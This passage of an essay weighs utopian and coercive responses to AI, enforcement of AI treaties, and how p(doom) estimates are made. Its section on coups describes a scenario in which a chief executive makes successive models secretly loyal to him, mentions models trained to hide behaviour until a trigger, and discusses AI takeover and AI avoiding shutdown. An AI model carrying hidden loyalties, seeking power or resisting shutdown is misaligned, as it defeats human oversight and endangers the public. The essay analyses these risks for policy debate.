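His best point is about the freedom to leave, which protected members of utopian communities better than modest aims did. Nobody could emigrate from a world government. The economist Bryan Caplan made a secular version of the argument in 2008, warning that a totalitarian world state would have no freer rivals to attract its subjects or defeat it.

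Thiel's evidence that such a state is forming is weak. He cites tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance, and complains that "It's become quite difficult to hide one's money." But countries that sign a tax treaty keep their own armies and can withdraw. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Self-interest doesn't make an argument false, so the more serious complaint is that the theory closes debate. If regulators serve the Antichrist, there is no point in asking whether a particular regulation is well designed.

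Thiel does not go as far as treating these opponents as evil, the step that Berlin and Pinker feared. In an essay written with Sam Wolfe, he treats the legionnaires as naive people who don't know whom they are helping. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes less charitable lectures that he gave in Nashville in September and October 2026. He accused Barack Obama and the pope of using AI's unpopularity to boost their own popularity, and said that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many people who work on AI.

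Reason also notes that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that Palantir's technology could be a tool for the Antichrist. A world state would need good surveillance software, which a company like Palantir could supply.

### How much enforcement would safety need?

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best support for Thiel's suspicion. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass, cities would not have lasted long, even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy one.

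Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. At present, police can't reliably prevent crimes, countries can't reliably solve shared problems, and among billions of people there are always some who want to cause destruction.

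Bostrom doesn't claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it's false. His most extreme remedy is for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI would watch the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom warns that such a system could itself make tyranny permanent. That would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition, so the tag would replace one existential risk with another. It would make sense only if someone could show that the risk it removed was larger.

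Training the most capable AI models still takes thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers and a great deal of electricity, so, unlike with the homemade bomb, inspectors could watch buildings instead of people. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they propose a treaty to put powerful chips under international monitoring. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 unmonitored, and would make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods. If a country defied the treaty and built a large data centre, the others would try diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, destroy the data centre, even if that country had nuclear weapons.

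Eight such chips cost roughly a quarter of a million dollars, so few households would notice the limit. The research ban is more troubling. As methods improve, fewer chips can do the same work, so the treaty depends on stopping people from publishing ideas, and possibly on lowering the chip limit later. Popper would have recognised this need to suppress new knowledge from the utopian plans he criticised.

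Brennan defends the threat of strikes as the kind of calculation nuclear powers have made since 1945. He adds that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI, possibly a permanent one, and can't see how anyone would enforce a moratorium without some threat of military force. That seems right for a worldwide ban, and anyone who proposes one should say what would happen to a country that refused.

Coercive rules don't usually lead to tyranny, though. Inspectors have visited factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. In the United States, companies can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market. Drug licensing saves some lives and loses others by delaying good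 medicines, but decades of it have not turned the country into a police state.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a less comfortable precedent for those who would restrain AI. The United States and its allies invaded largely because they believed Iraq had banned weapons. It had none of the stockpiles they described, and the war and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 civilians. Compliance with an AI treaty would be similarly hard to verify, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model can look much like one that runs permitted ones. Iraq is a better warning about such a treaty than the Antichrist is, because a mistake by several governments was enough to cause the disaster.

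Amodei proposes milder restrictions than a worldwide halt. He wants rules to be simple and to impose as little burden as possible, because they might coerce people who are right to doubt the danger. He rejects the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because he thinks it leads to a backlash. In January 2026 he wanted governments to start by requiring companies to be transparent about their models. He later published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal with it on testing the most advanced models. He would support much stronger measures if clear evidence of imminent danger appeared. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable if it comes early enough to act on, but governments write some of their worst laws in emergencies.

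### Violence so far

People have committed a little violence against AI and hardly any on its behalf. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. The police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors said he had carried a document warning of human extinction from AI. The protest group PauseAI condemned the attack. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat by a former member of another protest group, Stop AI, but no attack followed.

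Investigators have also linked six deaths between 2022 and 2025 to the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community. The dead include a Border Patrol agent, an elderly landlord and two of the group's associates. Some members feared advanced AI, but none of the killings seems to have been an attempt to stop it or speed it up.

Even the worst earlier violent campaign against technology was small by historical standards. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people between 1978 and 1995 because he thought industrial technology was destroying human freedom. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines, murdered a mill owner in 1812. Parliament had just made machine-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the government, which was defending the machines, hanged 17 men at York, more people than the Luddites had killed.

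Nobody appears to have killed anyone to speed up AI, although Torres has received death threats, which Brennan attributes to the internet in general. The absence of violence is weak evidence that accelerationists are more restrained than people who want to slow AI down, because accelerationists are mostly getting what they want. Almost two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, so a handful of attackers is very weak evidence about the others who share that view.

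### How close is the resemblance?

The table compares violent utopian governments with today's AI developers and with the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

| | Violent utopian governments | AI developers | A worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| State power | Controlled the army, police and courts | None of their own, but growing influence on governments | Would need governments to use force |
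| Demonised enemy | Central to most of them | Mostly harsh rhetoric | Mostly harsh rhetoric |
| Suppression of criticism | Prison or death | Dismissals, contracts and subpoenas | Would ban some research |
| Reversibility | Policies sometimes; deaths never | Poor if AI escapes control | Good for a law, worse for a surveillance system |
| Freedom to opt out | Usually blocked | People can refuse the product but not its wider effects | None for developers, or for patients waiting for cures |

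AI companies have tried to silence critics. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, though Google said she had resigned. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to several critics, including Nathan Calvin. These were abuses of power, but the targets could fight back. Gebru founded her own institute, and OpenAI dropped the agreements once journalists exposed them.

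Another test is whether either side is fanatical. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and others, says the most dangerous form of fanaticism combines three marks: certainty, hatred of an evil enemy, and willingness to use any means. Strong convictions alone don't meet this definition. Martin Luther King had them, but he built coalitions and rejected violence. Yudkowsky and Soares express certainty in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they want governments to enforce a treaty and don't describe AI researchers as evil. Andreessen compares delay to murder but proposes no punishment for it. None of the prominent people on either side clearly shows all three marks.

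However, what people say in advance is limited evidence of what they will do. Nyerere, for example, broke his promise not to force anyone into a village. Neither AI developers nor their opponents now have the power that made the worst utopian projects deadly, so the historical warning applies only weakly to both. It would apply much more strongly to a company that its government protected from rivals and critics, or to an AI inspectorate that no court or legislature could overrule.

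### Soldiers who can't refuse

AI could also weaken a protection that existed even under the worst governments. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always stop a ruler. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese authorities imprisoned him and sent in other soldiers, who killed hundreds of people, possibly more. But rulers who might face refusal have to be careful about what they order.

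Amodei fears that obedient AI would remove this limit. He worries that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. AI could also read a whole population's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, a job that once required a huge secret police force.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out three ways a small group could seize power, even in a democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to them. They could build AI with secret loyalties, or keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or invent weapons.

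Secret loyalties could spread in stages. Suppose a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. The chief executive privately tells it to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model makes its successors loyal to him too. Years later, the army buys robots that run on one of these models. If he then seized power, strikes would achieve little because machines would do the work, and he could discard even the people who had helped him.

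This scenario needs AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and armies would presumably test their robots. But researchers have already trained models to hide a behaviour until a trigger appears. A plotter also wouldn't need to control every robot. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

Plans to restrain AI can concentrate power, as can plans to build it. Some people want to end the race by merging all advanced development into one official project, but whoever ran it would have exclusive access to the most powerful AI systems. Forethought advises against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Keeping several projects makes a coup harder, but the projects still have a reason to race.

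Althaus and his co-authors add that AI which faithfully obeys a fanatic might be worse than AI that nobody controls. An uncontrolled AI might kill everyone because people were in its way, whereas a fanatic might want enemies to live and suffer. In their survey of 1,084 people, between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave consistent answers in favour of creating a hell to punish evil people forever, compared with between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The survey averaged only about 180 respondents per country, and endorsing hell in a questionnaire has no consequences. But the danger they describe would arise if even one such person gained control of a very powerful AI.

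If alignment means only that AI does what its controller intends, solving it would increase the danger of a coup. Forethought therefore wants AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup. It also wants armies to buy AI systems from several suppliers, so that no single person can direct enough of them to take over.

A rule that AI must obey the law would help against a coup but not against a bad law. Virginia sterilised Carrie Buck legally, with the Supreme Court's approval. A doctor could have refused to operate, which an AI bound always to obey the law would not do. Developers could train AI to refuse some lawful orders on ethical grounds, but then a private company would be deciding which orders an elected government could carry out. It would be safer for legislatures and courts to settle those limits in public, before anyone knows who will be in power when they apply. Forethought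 concedes that a strong enough leader could still remove many of the safeguards.

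## Where do the probabilities of very good and very bad outcomes come from?

The value of a safeguard or a delay depends partly on how likely disaster is without it. No historical record can settle that likelihood, because nobody has built superintelligence. People estimate it by asking AI researchers or skilled forecasters, by multiplying the chances of the steps leading to disaster, or by simply stating what they believe. Their estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Far fewer people have tried to estimate the chance of a very good outcome.

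### Asking AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. For one question, they assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

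In the 2023 survey, the median answer for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The mean was 9%, because a minority gave much larger numbers, including one in ten who said at least 25%. For an extremely good outcome, the median was 10%, down from 20% in a 2016 survey reported in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). About 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, and most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes the same range.

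AI Impacts also put three versions of a question about extinction to different groups of respondents, chosen at random.

| What might happen | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

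The probability in the bottom row should be no higher than the one in the top row, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction (someone could also use an AI under human control to build a terrible weapon). It is higher, probably because people find a disaster easier to believe in when the question describes how it happens.

The mean of 9% on the five-outcome question is also odd. That question covered every kind of extremely bad outcome, and respondents had to assume that the machines would exist, so its answers should have been the highest. People may give smaller numbers when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they give a single probability.

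Grace and colleagues mention a far more extreme case from 2023, in which college graduates' median estimate of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the answer format. The median was 5% among those who answered with a percentage and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered with odds after seeing examples of rare events. Someone who has barely thought about the subject might easily enter "5" as a percentage but would hardly ever enter "0.000007". AI researchers are more used to small numbers, so the format might sway them less.

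#### Who answers?

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes bias from differences in career or background less likely, but nobody can check the opinions of people who didn't reply. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives his reasons and objects that the questions take human-level AI for granted. That objection is fair for the five-outcome question but less so for the extinction questions, which mention only "future AI advances".

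Self-selection can have a large effect on these estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event, its audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the AI researchers' mean. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the people who volunteered to forecast AI progress during 2025 gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, compared with 38% or fewer of the researchers.

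People can also publish papers on AI without knowing the arguments about catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn them.

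AI researchers are also not especially good at predicting AI. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, but AI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture about three years later. This suggests that many of them had a rather different technology in mind. It doesn't show that their estimates of extinction are too low, since faster progress could bring either a very good or a very bad outcome sooner.

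#### Newer surveys

No later survey has clearly replaced these figures. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the 2024 results "should be out soon". In 2026 the Harvard paper still used the 2023 survey for comparison.

A team at University College London recently asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Few mentioned extinction, and UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that most aren't concerned about it. That goes a little too far, because a researcher may well worry most about something else and still think there is a 1% chance of extinction.

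*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, about 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster. The wording and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. Wanting a slowdown also doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks a very bad outcome is, since someone might want one because they think the risk is 1% and find that unacceptable.

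### Asking good forecasters

Superforecasters are people who predicted world events unusually accurately in past tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the nonprofit ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, and could win money for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

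The AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%. The two groups' estimates barely moved closer together after months of argument.

Superforecasters earned their records on questions that could be checked within a year or two. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. The organisers partly addressed this by rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, which encourages careful thought but also agreement. Neither group did well at forecasting AI's near future. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters had given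 only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

#### Why didn't they persuade each other?

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, later study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds.

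Resolving one of the best cruxes they identified would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. So the two groups weren't mainly disagreeing about what AI would do in the next few years. The sceptics thought that the claim that AI would cause extinction was extraordinary and needed very strong evidence, and that people are hard to kill off completely. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous enough to put the burden of proof on those who called it safe.

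The two groups disagreed much less when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and also counted a major fall in population or very low wellbeing as disasters. The sceptics' median was then 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Many of the sceptics expected serious trouble later, although someone who saw only the figures for 2100 would think they considered AI almost harmless.

#### The newer panel

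Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In June 2026 its members updated their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In the next round, covered in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they forecast the risk of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that would kill more than 10% of the world's population. The forecast risk was five times higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. This suggests that overall estimates differ so much partly because people who agree on how dangerous each speed is may expect different speeds.

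Asking the same people repeatedly lets researchers track how they change their minds and score their shorter-term forecasts. But LEAP has also had trouble with wording. In 2025 the institute reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match in 2030. A panellist could have answered "23%" either because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose it or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

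### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to show his reasoning instead of giving a single number. His 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
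| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Humans permanently lose power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

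This method is useful because it shows people where they disagree. Someone who thinks safe AI will be fairly easy to build can change the 40% in the third row and leave the rest alone. But small changes to every step can greatly change the result. Multiplying six steps at 80% each gives 26%, while six at 60% each gives about 5%, and hardly anybody could say why a step like "humans permanently lose power" deserves 80% rather than 60%. When Carlsmith's reviewers filled in their own numbers, their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

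#### How a long chain can understate the risk

People often make a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. They split an event into many steps and tend to give each a moderate probability, because 97% sounds overconfident. Multiplying these probabilities gives a low result whatever the event is, whereas six steps at 97% each would give 83%.

When people estimate the probability of each step, they also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance if it is hard and a 65% chance if it is easy. Someone who doesn't know which is true might give every step the average, 80%, and conclude that the chance of catastrophe is 26%. The right answer is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, which is 41%. Once the first few steps have happened, control is much more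 likely to be hard, so the later steps should get probabilities above 80%.

A chain also describes only one route to a bad outcome. Carlsmith's covers AI systems that seek power for themselves, but not a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule forever. An estimate of the total risk would have to include the other routes.

Long chains can overstate the risk too. Someone could list six things that must go right for humanity to survive, give each 80%, and conclude that the chance of disaster is 74%. Nate Soares made a version of this argument in his review of Carlsmith's report, saying that catastrophe was likely by default and that many things had to go well to avoid it. Whichever outcome is at the end of a long chain tends to look unlikely. A chain can also leave out points where people might notice the danger and stop. It seems sensible to build one chain towards disaster and another towards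 safety, then see how far the two probabilities are from adding up to 100%.

### What do individuals mean by their numbers?

Most of the figures in the news are one person's estimate, reported without the reasoning behind it. Three researchers have recently given figures of around 10%, but for different outcomes. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for human extinction and called that "ridiculously high". In November, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback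 and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

If the risk were the same every year, 10% in a decade would be about 1% a year. Christiano's figure is therefore roughly ten times Hubinger's for the coming year, though it is for a milder event. These details are easy to lose. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) warns readers not to be impressed by Hubinger's number, but misquotes his "within the next decade" as "by 2030".

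The table adds some of the best-known people in the debate. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so expertise alone doesn't explain why they disagree.

| Person | Figure or judgement | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date |
| Hinton (2024) | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within 30 years |
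| Yudkowsky (2025) | Close to certain | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with current methods |
| LeCun (by 2024) | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | No date |
| Christiano (2026) | About 10% | AI takeover | Within a year |
| Christiano (2026) | Near 50% | AI takeover | Within three years, if AI companies take no proactive steps |

Yudkowsky's judgement is conditional, so he could still expect humanity to survive if he thought governments would adopt his treaty. LeCun thinks that today's language models won't lead to human-level AI and that engineers will design safe systems, as they did with aeroplanes. Much of the gap between them is about what people will build, not just how dangerous it would be. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a dictatorship or a war as well as extinction.

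In 2024 Hinton said that he personally put the risk above 50%, but gave a lower number because other well-informed people were less worried. That is modest and reasonable, but it means that anyone who averages the experts' published figures will count some opinions twice. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that by November 2026 Hinton was telling an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

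#### Christiano's estimates

Christiano spoke at the same event, the Hinton Lectures, and began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover as he defines it could happen without killing everyone.

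Two months earlier he had spoken only of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. A reader could have taken that phrase to mean 1% or 30%. His later figures are more useful, partly because other people can check whether they are consistent with each other.

EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports both of Christiano's estimates in the table. If the first year's risk is 10%, the risk in each of the next two years would have to be about 25% for the total to reach 50%. So he expects the danger to grow quickly, unless the difference comes from the condition he attached to the longer estimate. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government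 would exist within a year. Combined with the 10%, this implies that such an AI would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over within that year. He also told Patel that no single current approach to controlling superintelligence had better than even odds of working.

Estimates made by the same person on the same date can differ depending on the event. In April 2023 Christiano published a 22% probability of an AI takeover, a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within those ten years. Either the 20% or the 46% could be accurately quoted as his p(doom).

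### Is survival enough for utopia?

If a person's p(doom) is 10%, the remaining 90% covers every other outcome, not just utopia. Humanity could survive and still have poverty and wars, or cure most diseases under an unpopular government. Most of the AI Impacts respondents put some probability on these middling futures.

The philosopher William MacAskill tries to separate the two questions in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought. He treats the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future would be if it did, as a share of the best it could realistically be. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of what it could, the expected value is 8%. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, while making the surviving civilisation's future as good as possible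 would raise it to 80%. These numbers are illustrative, but he does think humanity is much closer to the maximum on survival than on how well things go afterwards.

#### Why a near-best future might be hard to reach

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse begin their argument with a future of abundance, freedom and very happy citizens, which most people would call a utopia. They think it could still lose most of its potential value because of one serious moral mistake. Thomas More's ideal island had slaves, and many of his first readers probably didn't see the problem. People in an abundant future might make a similar mistake about animals or digital minds, or might waste nearly all the resources of space.

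How much one mistake matters depends on whether the parts of a good future add or multiply. Imagine a civilisation that scores 100% for happiness, freedom, knowledge and beauty, but 10% for how it treats digital minds. It achieves 82% of what it could have if we average the scores, but only 10% if we multiply them. Multiplying seems right if almost everyone in that civilisation is a digital mind and most of them are miserable, because the happiness of the rest wouldn't make up for it. But it seems too harsh for a minor flaw, such as dull public architecture.

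MacAskill considers two ways of reaching a near-best future, even though few possible futures are that good. People might come to agree on what is good and want to bring it about, or groups with different values might trade, so that each gets most of what it cares about. He isn't confident in either. Rich and secure people may not be interested in moral questions, and trade works badly if some groups make threats or one group holds all the power.

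But MacAskill's standard is extremely demanding. He compares the future with the best that an advanced civilisation could achieve, perhaps across many galaxies, so a world without cancer or poverty might score 1%. Amodei and most patients would be delighted with that world. On a person-affecting view, a very good future is also much easier to reach, since it requires good lives only for people who already exist. MacAskill's argument makes a near-best future seem unlikely, but it gives little reason to doubt that people's lives could become far better than they are now.

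#### Tomasik's doubts

Tomasik (2017), a writer on reducing suffering, reaches a similar conclusion with a lower standard. He thinks anything that deserves to be called a utopia is unlikely even if human values stay in control of the future, though he gives no figure and says he hasn't thought about it in great depth.

Like Berlin, he argues that people want incompatible things. Some would consider it dystopian to lock in any set of values permanently, and others to let good values erode. Some people might want to simulate wild nature, including animals that are eaten alive. He also expects scarcity to persist despite abundance. Someone who wants to turn as much matter as possible into happy minds will never have enough matter, and the agents who want the most will tend to acquire the most. A government could restrain them, but some people wouldn't call that a utopia either. Finally, whoever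 has the most power when human-level AI arrives, possibly an army or a dictator, will probably keep it.

His best point is the one about unlimited appetites, because it counters the assumption that enough wealth would end all serious conflict. His historical argument is weaker. He notes that there has never been a utopia, with perhaps a few small exceptions, and that democracy and the internet disappointed people who expected too much of them. But humanity has never gone extinct either, and he wouldn't accept that as proof that it can't. If powerful AI differs enough from earlier inventions to make extinction plausible, it may also differ enough to make a very good future plausible. He concedes that the dispute is partly about words, since a compromise everybody found tolerable might or might not count as a utopia.

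#### How little work has gone into the good end

AI Impacts followed up its question about extremely bad outcomes with three more about extinction, but asked no follow-up questions about extremely good ones. Its example of an extremely good outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing, which could describe anything from a very successful century to Bostrom's solved world. The Forecasting Research Institute built its 2022 tournament around catastrophes. Its newer panel forecasts how much AI will affect society by 2040, but an enormous effect could be good or bad. Nobody seems to have published a counterpart to Carlsmith's report that estimates the probability of a flourishing civilisation and includes reviewers' own estimates.

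One could estimate the probability of a very good outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps it requires. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe other than a permanent dictatorship. If it does, suppose there is an 80% chance that no small group seizes lasting control, then a 60% chance that the benefits reach nearly everyone, and then a 50% chance that society avoids any terrible moral mistake. The product is about 22%. This estimate has the same flaws as one that multiplies the steps leading to disaster. A society that had already avoided dictatorship and shared its wealth would probably be better than most at noticing its moral mistakes, so 50% may be too low for the last step.

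In this example, the chance of permanent disaster, including the dictatorship, is 28%. That leaves about 50% for futures that are neither catastrophic nor utopian. Most of human history falls in that middle range, which gets little attention from people who forecast either extreme.

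## Can these probabilities be trusted enough to act on?

Published estimates of AI's existential risk differ so much that they can't all be good guides to policy. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concluded that governments shouldn't rely on any of them, though they don't object to forecasting in general. They think a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a probability with no method behind it can't provide that justification. People would likewise ask for evidence if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

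### Three ways to defend a probability

Forecasters can estimate a probability from past frequency, as car insurers do using accidents among similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this doesn't work for AI-caused extinction because nothing similar enough has ever happened. Suggested comparisons include extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

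A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has struck a civilisation hard enough to end it, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters have no such theory for AI. Carlsmith's six steps look a little like one, but he assigned each probability by judgement.

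The remaining option is to trust forecasters with good track records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone who predicts elections well may know nothing about superintelligence. Predictive software has a similar weakness. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

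They add that scoring systems barely penalise forecasters for overestimating the probability of rare events. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to reliably identify the better one under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

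This makes the problem look worse than it is, because hardly any of those questions are about rare events. If a forecaster gave 500 unrelated events a 1% chance each, about five should happen. If none did, that would be strong evidence that the forecaster exaggerates small risks.

Something like this test has begun in a project described by Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*, where AI systems forecast losses caused by AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses. The systems put the probability of the largest at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but researchers don't yet know how far that skill extends to unusual ones.

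Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have withdrawn their argument. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research and plan to measure progress towards it. But their main proposal is resilience, which means preparing society to cope with harms nobody predicted.

### Refusing to give a number is still a choice

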